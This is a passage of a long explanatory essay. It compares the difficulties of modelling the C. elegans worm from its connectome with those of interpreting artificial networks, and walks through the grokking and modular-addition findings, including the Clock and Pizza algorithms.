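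Creamer and colleagues tested the model on worms whose recordings they had not used for fitting. They stimulated each neuron in the model and compared the responses of all the others with those in the real animals. The worms' responses vary a great deal, so even a perfect model of the average worm would predict a new recording imperfectly. The model reached 92% of that limit, which is a high score but doesn't mean that it explained 92% of what the neurons did.

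To test whether the wiring itself was responsible, the researchers scrambled it. Models with the same number of connections in the wrong places did much worse. Adding connections that the diagram lacks did not improve the predictions. The Transmitter makes the stronger claim that a model in which any neuron could connect to any other performed poorly. This is plausible, because a model with many more numbers to estimate from the same recordings can easily fit their noise.

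An earlier study with a different kind of model supports the same conclusion. Mi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Connectome-constrained latent variable models of whole-brain neural activity*, fitted a simulation of the worm's neurons to recordings, withholding the activity of some neurons. The simulation predicted the withheld activity significantly better when it was constrained by the wiring diagram.

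### Why both results can be true

The 2023 simulation combined the wiring diagram with the best available guesses about everything else, and it did not predict how the worm's neurons respond. The 2024 model could not have been built from the 1986 map alone, because researchers needed recordings to learn the missing numbers. Once they had those recordings, the diagram helped a great deal.

The refit in the 2023 study is harder to reconcile with the later result, because it too used the recordings to set the signs and strengths. The results probably differ because the researchers fitted and scored the two models differently. Randi and colleagues did the refit by treating the network as linear and settled at a steady level. They then put the fitted numbers back into the more complicated simulation, with its assumed timescales and nonlinear responses. They acknowledge that any errors in those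 assumptions would explain part of the disagreement. Creamer and colleagues used the same linear model for fitting and testing, so the numbers they estimated could partly offset any errors in its form. They also allowed for the worms' variability when scoring their model, whereas the earlier score compared the simulation with perfect agreement.

The wired model succeeded without extrasynaptic signals, and Leifer told The Transmitter that "most signaling is happening along the wires". Creamer added that wireless signalling may still matter greatly for an individual connection, and that differences between animals could hide some of its effect. The comparison is also limited because, according to Randi and colleagues, any neuron in the worm can reach any other in at most four steps. A fitted model can therefore imitate a diffusing signal by strengthening a chain of synapses that happens to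 join the two neurons, and so predict the response correctly with the wrong route.

Hannes Buelow, a neuroscientist at the Albert Einstein College of Medicine who worked on neither study, said the result could be "a significant advance" but that researchers can't tell where the causality in the model comes from. He suggested testing the model on a part of the worm that researchers understand fairly well, such as the sensory system. If the fitted numbers there matched known synapses, researchers would have more reason to trust them elsewhere.

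A smaller model shows how much recorded data can go into a convincing result. In *A data-driven biophysical network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, Morrison and Young (2025) simulated 15 neurons that control whether the worm moves forward or backward. They took the locations of the connections and the strengths of the gap junctions from the wiring diagram, and used 22 whole-brain recordings to estimate the sign and strength of each chemical synapse. The simulated neurons switched between forward and backward states at nearly the same times as in a real worm. But the model also received the recorded activity of 112 other neurons from that worm as input, which presumably already contained some information about when to switch. To keep the model simple enough to analyse, Morrison and Young also left out the signals that the 15 neurons send back to the 112.

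### When a task or a few recordings can fill the gaps

Fitting a model to recordings from nearly every neuron is possible in a worm but not yet in most animals. Research on the fruit fly suggests another way to find the missing numbers, using knowledge of what a circuit is for. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen et al., 2024) describes an artificial network with the measured wiring of 64 cell types in the part of the fly's brain that detects motion. The wiring did not specify the properties of individual neurons and synapses, so Lappalainen and colleagues set those values by training the network to detect motion. The trained network predicted the activity of the real cells, though it had not been trained on recordings of them.

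Besides the wiring diagram, the fly model needed a correct description of the circuit's task. Biologists had studied motion detection for decades and could describe it precisely. This would be much harder for the ring of nerve fibres in the worm's head, since nobody has a full list of its tasks. Even knowing the task may not be enough to determine a circuit's settings, since very different settings produced the same rhythm in the lobster models described earlier. A task and a wiring diagram together exclude many more settings than a task alone, but how many remain depends on the circuit.

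Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, studied this problem mathematically, using a "teacher" network that stands for a real brain and a "student" that has the same synaptic weights but isn't given the properties of the teacher's neurons. They found that a student trained to match the teacher's output can often do so while its neurons behave quite differently from the teacher's. Training the student to also match recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons was enough to make its remaining neurons behave like the teacher's.

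This is encouraging for anyone who has a large connectome and can record only part of the brain. It also explains why a wiring diagram can be nearly useless alone but very valuable when combined with some recordings, as it was in the worm. However, the student in the theory starts with the sign and strength of every synapse, which the worm's diagram leaves out.

### Measuring everything in the same worm

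All the worm models so far combine wiring from some animals with neural activity from others. But Randi and colleagues found that one neuron's response to another could differ in size, timing and even sign between trials and between worms. Their atlas averages over these differences. When two worms respond differently, nobody can check whether they also had different synapses, different receptors or only a different internal state.

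In *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (The Transmitter, 2025), Edward Boyden and Konrad Kording propose collecting all the measurements from the same worm, and repeating this for many worms. Researchers would first stimulate neurons in the living animal, singly and in groups, and record the responses throughout its nervous system. They would then preserve the worm and map its synapses and molecules with methods such as expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue so that a light microscope can show much finer detail. With both kinds of data from each animal, Boyden and Kording hope to learn how a neuron's molecules determine its electrical behaviour, and to use that knowledge to simulate the whole worm.

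Several of the tools already work on an entire worm, but nobody has combined them on the scale that Boyden and Kording have in mind. Converting a map of molecules into a working neuron is also an unsolved problem. Boyden and Kording suggest using computational models to estimate what each molecule does, or measuring it by disturbing proteins one by one in living cells.

Leifer's group has a more immediate plan to address two gaps in its own atlas. It intends to use optical sensors to follow neuropeptides as they spread after stimulating a neuron. Leifer would also like to put worms into a state such as hunger or arousal and see how the pattern of signals changes. That could show whether some synapses that appeared silent in the atlas become active when the worm needs them.

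Boyden and Kording want researchers to test any whole-worm model on predictions that could prove wrong. A researcher might delete an ion channel from the simulated worm, record how its neurons respond, and then delete the gene for that channel from a real worm to see whether the real neurons respond the same way.

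## Which of the worm's difficulties arise in networks whose every weight is known?

Interpretability researchers start with the kind of complete record that Boyden and Kording hope to get from a single worm. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that they can measure, repeat and alter both a language model's training and its internal operations, which nobody can do with a brain. Several of the worm's difficulties therefore don't arise in artificial networks. Others come from the way networks compute, so they remain even when every weight is known.

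### Missing measurements

A file of weights gives the sign and strength of every connection. The program that runs the network specifies how each neuron responds, so there are no unknown ion channels. The program also contains every route by which one neuron can affect another, so no signals travel outside the connections as neuropeptides do in the worm. Researchers can run the same input twice, changing one activation the second time, and attribute any difference to that change.

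Recent work on the fruit fly shows how much missing numbers can harm a simulation. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) simulated 172,433 neurons from a map of one fly's brain and nerve cord. They based each connection's strength on its synapse count and its sign on the transmitter that software had predicted from the images. They took all other settings unchanged from an earlier model.

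Some parts of this simulation worked, and others failed for reasons also seen in the worm. In a real fly, a neuron called the giant fibre triggers the escape jump partly through gap junctions, which the map omits. The simulated giant fibre did not activate its motor neuron until the researchers added a connection by hand. An odour also activated 68% of the simulated Kenyon cells, which flies use to learn about smells, compared with 5–10% in living flies. Weakening one class of synapse to 15% of its nominal strength brought the typical figure down to 6.8%.

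Even small errors in connection strength can matter. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) describes networks that use the wiring of the fly's compass, a circuit that tracks which way the fly is facing. When the researchers changed all the weights by 1%, in the most damaging combination they could find, the median error rose from 3.0 to 21.1 degrees. Random errors would usually do less harm, but a strength estimated from synapse counts is likely to be off by much more than 1%.

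Artificial networks have no measurement errors of this kind, so this part of the worm's history is no reason to be pessimistic about interpretability.

### Context, interaction and individual differences

Two of the worm's remaining difficulties also appeared in Minnick and colleagues' simulation of a fly, which may be a poor copy of the animal but is an artificial network in which every number is known.

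One difficulty is that a neuron's effect depends on what the rest of the network is doing. DNa01 is a neuron that helps a walking fly to steer. In an otherwise silent network, stimulating the left DNa01 gave the left legs' motor neurons more drive than the right legs'. With a little random background activity in every neuron, the same stimulation reduced the drive on the left and increased it on the right. The connections were identical both times. DNa01's inhibitory effects could not show in the silent network because there was no activity to suppress.

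The same thing happens in very small artificial networks. On inputs where a ReLU neuron outputs zero, its outgoing weights make no difference, which is why ARC had to analyse its ten-weight network one wedge at a time. In a transformer, how much an attention head draws from each earlier token depends on the text, so one head can do different jobs in different passages. The problem is milder than in the worm because researchers can see a network's internal state and set it to whatever they like, whereas they must partly guess a worm's hunger or arousal, but they still cannot try every possible text.

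Parts of a network also interact, so studying them one at a time can be misleading. Minnick and colleagues silenced 11 types of excitatory neuron in the fly's smell pathway. Silencing the most influential type reduced the share of active Kenyon cells from 68% to 50%, while silencing any one of the other ten made almost no difference. Adding up these separate effects predicts that 40% would stay active with all 11 types silenced, but only 3% did. The ten types that seemed dispensable were compensating for one another, much as parts of a language model can compensate for a part that researchers have switched off. Testing every combination would solve this for 11 types, which have 2,048 combinations, but the number doubles with each extra part.

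Trained networks also differ from one another, as individual worms do. Training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed, and networks with different seeds can end up doing the same task in different ways, as researchers found with networks that learned modular addition. In the fly compass study, networks with the real wiring were still about 88 degrees off after training with one of three seeds, which is roughly as bad as guessing, although training worked with the other two.

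The anatomists combined several worms into one map, so differences between individuals made the map itself less precise. A file of weights describes one network, and every copy of that network is identical, so variation does not make that network harder to understand. Variation becomes an obstacle when researchers want to apply their findings to a different network, as they must to learn anything about frontier models from toy networks.

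### A microprocessor as a model organism

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested what neuroscientists' usual methods would reveal if their data were perfect. They chose the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. Engineers understand it completely. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then changes a number in a register (a small internal store) or sends a result elsewhere. Its arithmetic unit contains adders made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. A good method should recover at least some of this organization.

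The Visual6502 team had already dissolved the chip's casing in hot acid, photographed the silicon and traced the connections of 3,510 transistors. Their map was accurate enough for a simulation that ran real games. Jonas and Kording therefore started with a faithful simulation, which worm researchers have wanted for decades. They treated Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall as the chip's "behaviours", and recorded every transistor while each game started up. Nobody played the games, because the simulation was too slow and had no working controls.

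They then damaged one transistor at a time by fixing it in the "on" position, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Damage to 1,565 transistors had no effect on any game, and damage to 1,560 stopped all three. Another 200 were necessary for two games and 186 for only one. Each of those 186 helps with a simple operation, such as addition, that one game happened to need while starting up and the others did not, so a neuroscientist who called some of them "Donkey Kong transistors" would be mistaken.

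Other standard analyses produced results that looked like brain data and were just as hard to use:

- Some transistors switched on and off at rates closely related to the brightness of the latest pixel. Jonas and Kording knew that the five they examined had no direct role in setting it.
- Average activity in different areas of the chip showed rhythms resembling brain waves, which were by-products of the computation.
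- A test called Granger causality, which asks whether one signal's past helps to predict another's future, found some real connections. In Pitfall it also missed an obvious one, from the store that holds arithmetic results to the registers.
- Reducing the activity of all the transistors to six underlying patterns revealed the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Both findings were correct, but neither explains how the chip processes information.

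Interpretability researchers use methods similar to several of these when they ablate parts of a network, look for inputs that activate a neuron, or search the network's activations for a smaller set of patterns. The study is a good reason to distrust such results when nobody has tested the method on a system with a known answer. *Predictive coding and stochastic resonance as fundamental principles of auditory perception* (2022) calls such testing a "seminal principle". But the study does not show that complete data are useless. Jonas and Kording blamed the current methods, and thought that someone who knew to look for adders could have found them.

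Neuroscientists were divided. Jonas told Science News (*What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*) that some people at a 2015 workshop said they'd had the same idea years earlier, while others accused him of attacking a straw man. Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". He pointed out that brains vary in how they respond to the same situation and have spare circuits that compensate for damage. He added that a chip can run any program, whereas in a brain "the software is the hardware".

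Variability and spare circuits in brains do not excuse the methods' failure on the chip, because both should make lesions and recordings harder to interpret. Sejnowski's point about software is stronger, because the games' programs were stored outside the processor, and no study of its transistors alone could have explained how Donkey Kong differs from Pitfall. A trained network is more like a brain in this respect, because its weights contain what it has learned. It may therefore be a fairer test of the methods than the chip, but it lacks the chip's main advantage, a design that engineers can look up.

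*On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) had already suggested trained networks as a test. It considered a network for which researchers know all the connections, the behaviour of every neuron, the learning rule and the entire training history, and asked what it would mean to understand that network. According to the paper, the answer was unlikely to explain directly how far more complex brains work, but it might help neuroscientists choose better questions and experiments.

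### A worm's brain in a fly's body

In early 2026 the company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. According to *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, Eon had joined two existing models: a simulation of about 140,000 neurons in the fly's brain and a virtual fly body. Events in a virtual world stimulated the neurons, and selected neurons directed the body. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that the company also used deep reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to earn a reward. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, conceded that the result was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

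Within weeks, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) answered with a deliberately absurd model in *The digital sphinx*. They used a simulation of the worm's 302 neurons to control a virtual fly, although worms have no legs. In the fly's body, 148 sensors measured the angles of its legs and body and how these were changing. The researchers mixed those signals at random and fed them to the worm's 82 sensory neurons. An artificial network called a decoder converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for 42 actuators in the fly's legs. After they trained the decoder to imitate the leg movements of real flies, the virtual fly walked realistically.

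Only the decoder was trained. The worm's connections and the random mixing of the inputs stayed fixed. As the legs moved, the sensors sent rhythmic signals into the worm's network, which passed them on in scrambled form. The decoder only had to find a combination of the motor neurons' activity that gave the right command at each moment. Brunton and colleagues say that a randomly connected network would have worked equally well. Engineers use this arrangement, a fixed random network with a trained output, and call it reservoir computing.

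*The digital sphinx* does not include that comparison, however. One of the three reviewers whose reports the journal eLife published with the paper asked for it, and suggested replacing the worm's network with a random one, a shuffled connectome or some other simple system. Another pointed out that worms also move rhythmically, so the decoder might have exploited a real rhythm-producing circuit in the worm. The third doubted that the model was obviously meaningless, and suspected that a less rhythmic task, such as navigating by sight, would have been harder. That reviewer also asked how anyone could have recognised the model as bad if it had contained a fly's brain.

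Minnick and colleagues' fly simulation partly answers this question. They connected the brain to the body with two fixed rules instead of a trained decoder. In arenas with walls, the virtual fly reached 95% of the odour sources. When they scrambled the wiring but kept the number and signs of each neuron's connections, it reached only 18%, so the real wiring did matter. But the rules and the body model produced the steps and determined which way to turn, while the simulated brain mainly supplied one number, which set how strongly the fly approached or avoided the smell. In an arena with three sources, the scrambled fly reached an average of 0.10 sources. When the researchers fixed the brain's output number near its normal value, the scrambled fly reached an average of 2.55.

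Comparisons between real and scrambled wiring need care, because an unfair one can easily make the wiring look important. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) reports that a trained controller learned faster with the fly's real wiring than with scrambled or random wiring. Dhiman (2026), in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, at first found a similar advantage in a model of fly vision, but both networks had started with settings from a model already trained on the real wiring. When both started from the same random settings, the advantage in accuracy disappeared. Dhiman compared the networks after only five and ten training steps, so longer training might still reveal a difference.

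A model that outperforms a scrambled network benefits from its wiring, but it may still work differently from the animal. To find out, researchers have to check the model's internal activity, as Lappalainen and colleagues did when they compared their motion-detecting network with recordings from the fly's visual system. The lobster models and ARC's handmade network had already shown that very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. The sphinx also shows that a flexible trained part can produce realistic behaviour with almost anything attached to it.

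Interpretability researchers can make the same mistake even when they look inside a network. In a method called causal abstraction, they propose an algorithm that the network might be using and fit a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's intermediate values. They then replace one of those values with its counterpart from another input and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently flexible map can match any network to any algorithm. On the task of working out who receives something in a sentence, such maps got a perfect score even for language models with random weights, which had learned nothing.

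Like the sphinx's decoder, the map was doing the computation itself. Restricting the map to linear combinations of activations avoids this problem, but a linear map could miss information that the network stores in a more complicated way. Sutter and colleagues also found that the map needed for a perfect score became simpler during training. A match through a simple map is therefore much better evidence than a match through a complicated one, especially if the same map fails on an untrained network.

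### A worm has many behaviours and a toy network has one

A toy network is more like the worm's touch reflex than the whole worm, so calling it the *C. elegans* of interpretability gives it too much credit. The worm uses the same 302 neurons for everything it does, while a toy network has one task, which its designers chose. The touch reflex was an unusually easy case, and it is the one researchers explained most successfully.

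Testing the methods on a network with only one task makes them look better than they are. Jonas and Kording thought they would have learned more from lesions if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation. If a toy network only adds numbers, a researcher who finds a necessary part can reasonably say that it helps with addition. The same experiment on a network with many tasks could produce another "Donkey Kong transistor", because a part that is necessary for one task may do something much more general.

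Toy tasks are also unusually simple. A network that labels photographs also has only one task, but Lillicrap and Kording report that such networks cannot readily be compressed below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and that people cannot make sense of even the compressed versions. They think researchers would do better to study how a network learns, because the training procedure can be described much more briefly than the trained network.

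These advantages make failures on toy networks more worrying. Worm researchers can reasonably attribute much of what they cannot explain to missing measurements, but ARC knows every weight in its 432-weight network and still cannot explain some of its neurons.

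## How was a transformer that does modular addition taken apart?

The best-known full decomposition of a toy network is in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer to add two whole numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. This is modular addition, which also describes adding hours on a clock, where 10 plus 3 makes 1. The transformer has about 226,000 weights, more than 500 times as many as the ARC network that still has unexplained neurons. It was easier to explain than its size suggests because a few lines of trigonometry describe most of what it computes.

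### The task and the late jump

The network takes three tokens as input: a, b and an equals sign. Each number from 0 to 112 has an embedding, a list of 128 learned values that represents it at the start of the calculation. Four attention heads carry information about a and b to the equals sign, and an MLP layer of 512 ReLU neurons transforms that information. The network then scores each of the 113 possible answers and outputs the one with the highest score.

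Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of inputs and tested it on the rest. They also used weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step of training, so that only weights that help reduce the training loss stay large.

The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the test pairs, so it had evidently memorised the answers. Its test accuracy stayed low for thousands of epochs (passes through the training data), then rose abruptly to nearly 100% at around 10,000 epochs. Researchers call this late jump from memorising to generalising "grokking".

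### Adding numbers by adding angles

The trained network represents each number as a position on several circles at once. Each circle has its own frequency k, a whole number that sets how far apart consecutive numbers are. On the circle with frequency k, the number a has the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The calculation has three steps.

First, the embeddings supply the cosine and sine of wa and wb. Next, the attention and MLP layers combine these to get the cosine and sine of the summed angle, using two identities from school trigonometry:

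cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, the output weights compare the summed angle with the angle of each candidate answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The last step doesn't need to multiply activations again, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants for each c and the network can store them as weights. The result, cos(w(a + b − c)), reaches its maximum of 1 when a + b − c is a multiple of 113, which means c is the right answer. The score for c is the sum of these cosines over all the circles.

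A modulus of 5 is small enough to work by hand. With k = 1, consecutive numbers are 72° apart, so a = 3 is at 216° and b = 4 is at 288°. Their cosines are −0.81 and 0.31, and their sines are −0.59 and −0.95. The two identities give a cosine of −0.81 and a sine of 0.59 for the sum, which is the angle 144°. The number 2 sits at 144°, and 3 + 4 = 7 does leave a remainder of 2. The five candidates score as follows:

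| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

With 113 numbers on the circle, neighbours are about 3.2° apart. The cosine of that angle is 0.9985, so the nearest wrong answer scores only about 0.0015 lower than the right one. Changing the frequency k doesn't help, because 113 is prime and a different k only reorders the numbers on the circle. A network with one circle would have to multiply its scores by several thousand to give the right answer a high probability, and weight decay penalises weights that large.

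Two frequencies work much better than one. At k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right answer. At k = 35 it scores −0.990, so its total is about 0.01, compared with 2 for the right answer. An answer that is wrong by 16 scores high at both of these frequencies, but its score at k = 52 is negative. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied in most detail used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

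*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proved that the number of frequencies needed to put the right answer comfortably ahead grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 113, the paper's formula implies that six frequencies picked at random have at least a 90% chance of putting the right answer more than 0.6 ahead of every other answer.

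### How the network multiplies

The identities multiply one activation by another, as in cos(wa) × cos(wb), whereas an ordinary weight multiplies an activation by a constant. Attention can multiply activations together because a head scales the information it takes from each token by an amount that depends on the input. Nanda and colleagues found two heads that multiply activations this way, each at a single frequency. The other two heads mainly make the sines and cosines larger.

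The MLP layer can also compute products, though it only adds its inputs and applies the ReLU. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how this works in a network with no attention, a modulus of 23 and 512 neurons. Each neuron responds at one frequency and has a phase, φ, which shifts its wave around the circle. Its input is cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ).

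He and colleagues did much of the mathematics with neurons that square their input, which is easier to analyse than a ReLU. Squaring the sum produces a cross term, and another identity turns it into

2 cos(wa + φ) cos(wb + φ) = cos(w(a + b) + 2φ) + cos(w(a − b))

The neuron's outgoing weight to answer c follows the wave cos(wc + 2φ), whose phase is twice the input phase. Multiplying this by the first part of the cross term gives half of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is the score the network must compute, plus a term that depends on φ. Neurons that share a frequency have phases spread evenly around the circle, so the terms that depend on φ cancel when the network adds up the neurons' contributions. He and colleagues compare this to a majority vote among noisy voters.

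The cancellation isn't perfect. Squaring also produces cos²(wa + φ) and cos²(wb + φ), and these leave peaks half as high at c = 2a and c = 2b. The correct answer still has the highest peak, but the network computes what He and colleagues call a "flawed indicator function".

Their analysis also explains where the frequencies come from. At the start of training, every neuron's random weights contain a little of every frequency. In each neuron, the frequency that starts out largest and best aligned grows fastest and crowds out the others. Two otherwise identical networks with different random starts will therefore usually end up with different frequencies.

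### The evidence for the algorithm

Nanda and colleagues first looked for repeating patterns using a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into waves of different frequencies. Of the 56 frequencies possible with a modulus of 113, only six were noticeably present in the embeddings, and later parts of the network made significant use of five. The activity of the attention heads and neurons also rose and fell in waves as a and b varied.

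The researchers then checked each step, because periodic weights alone don't show what a network does with them. They combined the MLP's output weights and the final layer into one table that converts neuron activations into scores. Ten patterns, the cosine and sine at each of the five frequencies, reproduced this table with an error below 0.55%. When the researchers measured the neurons' activity along the ten matching directions, they found the cosines and sines of w(a + b), as the algorithm requires. A single wave accounted for 93–98% of the variation along each direction.

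The description is also very short. The network assigns about 1.4 million scores, one for each combination of a, b and c. A sum of five cosines, each with one fitted coefficient, accounts for 95% of the variation in these scores.

The next step was to run ablations. The table below gives the test loss, which is lower when the network puts more probability on the right answer. Assigning equal probability to all 113 answers gives a loss of 4.73.

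| Change to the network | Test loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace 433 neurons with formulas in one frequency each | 0.00000025 |
| Replace all the scores with the sum of five cosines | 0.00000005 |
| Delete everything in the scores except the five frequencies | 0.00000007 |
| Delete the ten directions from the neurons' activity | 5.27 |

Removing the ten directions makes the network do worse than guessing, and removing almost everything else makes it do better than before. Because the explanation passes both tests, the evidence is stronger than an ordinary ablation would give, and it would be hard to argue that some other mechanism produces the answers.

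The improvement means that the formula isn't an exact copy of the network. The 5% of variation it leaves out seems to be mostly noise that makes the network slightly worse, but an exhaustive decomposition would have to account for it. The researchers also found no good single-frequency formula for the other 79 neurons. Fitting a formula to a neuron's activity describes what the neuron computes but doesn't derive it from the weights. Later researchers tried to close this gap with proofs.

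Four more networks with different random starts gave similar results, using three or four frequencies each. So did networks with two layers, other prime moduli or more training data. Nanda and colleagues report that all the networks they trained with weight decay used some version of this algorithm if they generalised.

### Gradual learning beneath the sudden jump

Once the researchers knew the final algorithm, they could look for it in earlier versions of the network. They defined two progress measures, quantities that change steadily while the network's test results don't. The first, restricted loss, is the loss when only the key frequencies are kept in the scores. It measures how well the new algorithm would do without interference. The second, excluded loss, is the loss on the training pairs when the key frequencies are removed, and it measures how well the network could still do by memory.

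For the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised the training data. Excluded loss fell along with ordinary training loss, so the key frequencies were contributing nothing. From then until about epoch 9,400, training and test loss both stayed flat, but the circuit for modular addition was forming. Excluded loss rose, which means the network was relying less on memory, and restricted loss began to fall.

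Test accuracy jumped in a third phase, between about epochs 9,400 and 14,000. The circuit was largely in place by then, so the jump came mostly from weight decay removing the memorised answers that had been obscuring the circuit's output.

Weight decay seems to drive the whole process. Without it or anything similar, the network never generalised and excluded loss never rose. The amount of training data matters too. With 60% or more of the pairs, the network generalised with no delay, and with 20% or less it had still not generalised after 40,000 epochs. This is probably because memorising more examples takes larger weights, while a general rule needs the same weights however many examples it covers.

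Barez and colleagues describe a later theory based on this competition between a memorising and a generalising circuit. The theory predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when trained further on too little data, and experiments confirmed it. Confirming a new prediction is better evidence for the theory than fitting the original training curves.

The progress measures are hard to use as a warning system because Nanda and colleagues had to finish training, decompose the network and identify its frequencies before they could compute either one. Even then, they couldn't predict when the jump would come. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) uses a measure that doesn't depend on one network's frequencies: the share of the variation in the hidden features that depends only on a + b. Researchers can calculate this from the first epoch, but only because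 they know that the right answer depends on a + b. For most abilities of a frontier model, nobody knows such a rule.

### Clocks and pizzas

Soon afterwards, Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained similar transformers and found that some of them did modular addition differently (*The Clock and the Pizza*, 2023). They used a modulus of 59 and compared two designs. One was a standard transformer like Nanda's. The other had its attention fixed so that it always drew equally on a and b, which left all the computation to the MLP layer. They named Nanda's algorithm the Clock and the other algorithm the Pizza.

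The Pizza algorithm also begins with numbers on a circle, but instead of multiplying, it takes the point halfway between a and b. In the example with modulus 5, the numbers 3 and 4 are at 216° and 288°, so their midpoint lies in the direction of 252°. The numbers 0 and 2 have the same remainder when added as 3 and 4 do, and their midpoint lies in the opposite direction, at 72°, as does the midpoint of 1 and 1. All pairs with the same remainder have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to determine which line the midpoint is on. This amounts to finding a pair of opposite slices of the pizza.

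To treat the two ends of a line alike, the network needs something like an absolute value, which ReLU neurons can easily provide. The resulting score is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and it makes the Pizza unreliable when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle. The distance is 0.81 for 3 and 4, but only 0.31 for 0 and 2. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is at the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the network can't distinguish these pairs.

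Using several circles reduces the problem, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues left the Pizza network with one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and the errors occurred at particular values of a − b, as the formula predicts. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%. The standard transformer reached 100% with three circles, and its accuracy with one circle did not depend on a − b.

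Zhong and colleagues developed two measures to sort networks automatically. Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly small changes to the embeddings of a and b affect the scores. It should be high in a Pizza, and it was 99% for the network with fixed attention and 33% for the standard one. Distance irrelevance runs from 0 to 1 and is low when the right answer's score depends heavily on a − b. It was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the standard one.

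They then trained networks that mixed fixed and ordinary attention in different proportions. Networks with more ordinary attention tended to learn the Clock, and wider networks tended to learn the Pizza, probably because extra width helps the MLP layer more than it helps attention. The switch between the two was fairly sharp, though some networks seemed to use Clocks on some circles and Pizzas on others.

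These experiments covered only networks whose embeddings form clean circles, and left most of the networks that reached 100% accuracy unexplained. Among those with one layer, 34% passed the test for circularity. Among those with two, three or four layers, between 6% and 12% did. Some of the others had embeddings that formed lines or looping three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for future study. Their threshold was strict, so networks that failed the test may still use waves in a messier form.

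### Is there one algorithm after all?

Universality is the hypothesis that different networks trained on similar tasks learn the same features and circuits. Clocks and Pizzas looked like a clear counterexample, since the two kinds of network had the same task and nearly the same design. If universality fails even for networks this similar, researchers have little reason to expect a circuit from a toy network to appear in a language model.

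McCracken and colleagues argue that both are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how to identify a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder means it could be 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second means it could be 10, 23, 36 and so on. The number must be 10, because no other number below 91 is on both lists.

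The network's frequencies narrow down the answer much as dividing by factors would, although a prime such as 113 has no factors to divide by. At k = 14, numbers that differ by 8 look almost the same, so a high score shows only that the answer belongs to a family such as 2, 10, 18 and 26. At k = 35, the numbers that look alike differ by 42. Combining a few frequencies leaves one candidate that belongs to every family.

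This account fits both kinds of transformer and plain MLP networks, with one to four layers. Networks trained with a modulus of 66, which isn't prime, also gave it some support, because all the designs favoured frequencies that divide the numbers into exact families. McCracken and colleagues say they don't know how many neurons each frequency needs, or why plain networks with one hidden layer use every possible frequency unless they have trainable embeddings.

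An account this abstract covers more networks but gives less detail. The Clock and the Pizza both use several frequencies to narrow down the answer, but the Pizza is weaker when the two input numbers are opposite each other on a circle. To predict which inputs a network will get wrong when a circle is damaged, we have to know which of the two algorithms it uses.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make a more specific claim, that the two designs really do compute the same thing. Their argument begins with the input to each neuron in the first MLP layer, which is close to cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) in both designs. This equals

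(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) cos φ − (sin(wa) + sin(wb)) sin φ

So every neuron at that frequency receives a mixture of the same two quantities, cos(wa) + cos(wb) and sin(wa) + sin(wb). These are twice the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint. If the formula is right, the networks thought to use the Clock algorithm also use the Pizza algorithm.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues checked this on one Clock and one Pizza network that Zhong's team had published. In the group of neurons they examined in each network, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation, and the points formed the same filled disc. Hundreds of newly trained networks showed a similar pattern. They conclude that the Clock, as Zhong described it, is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

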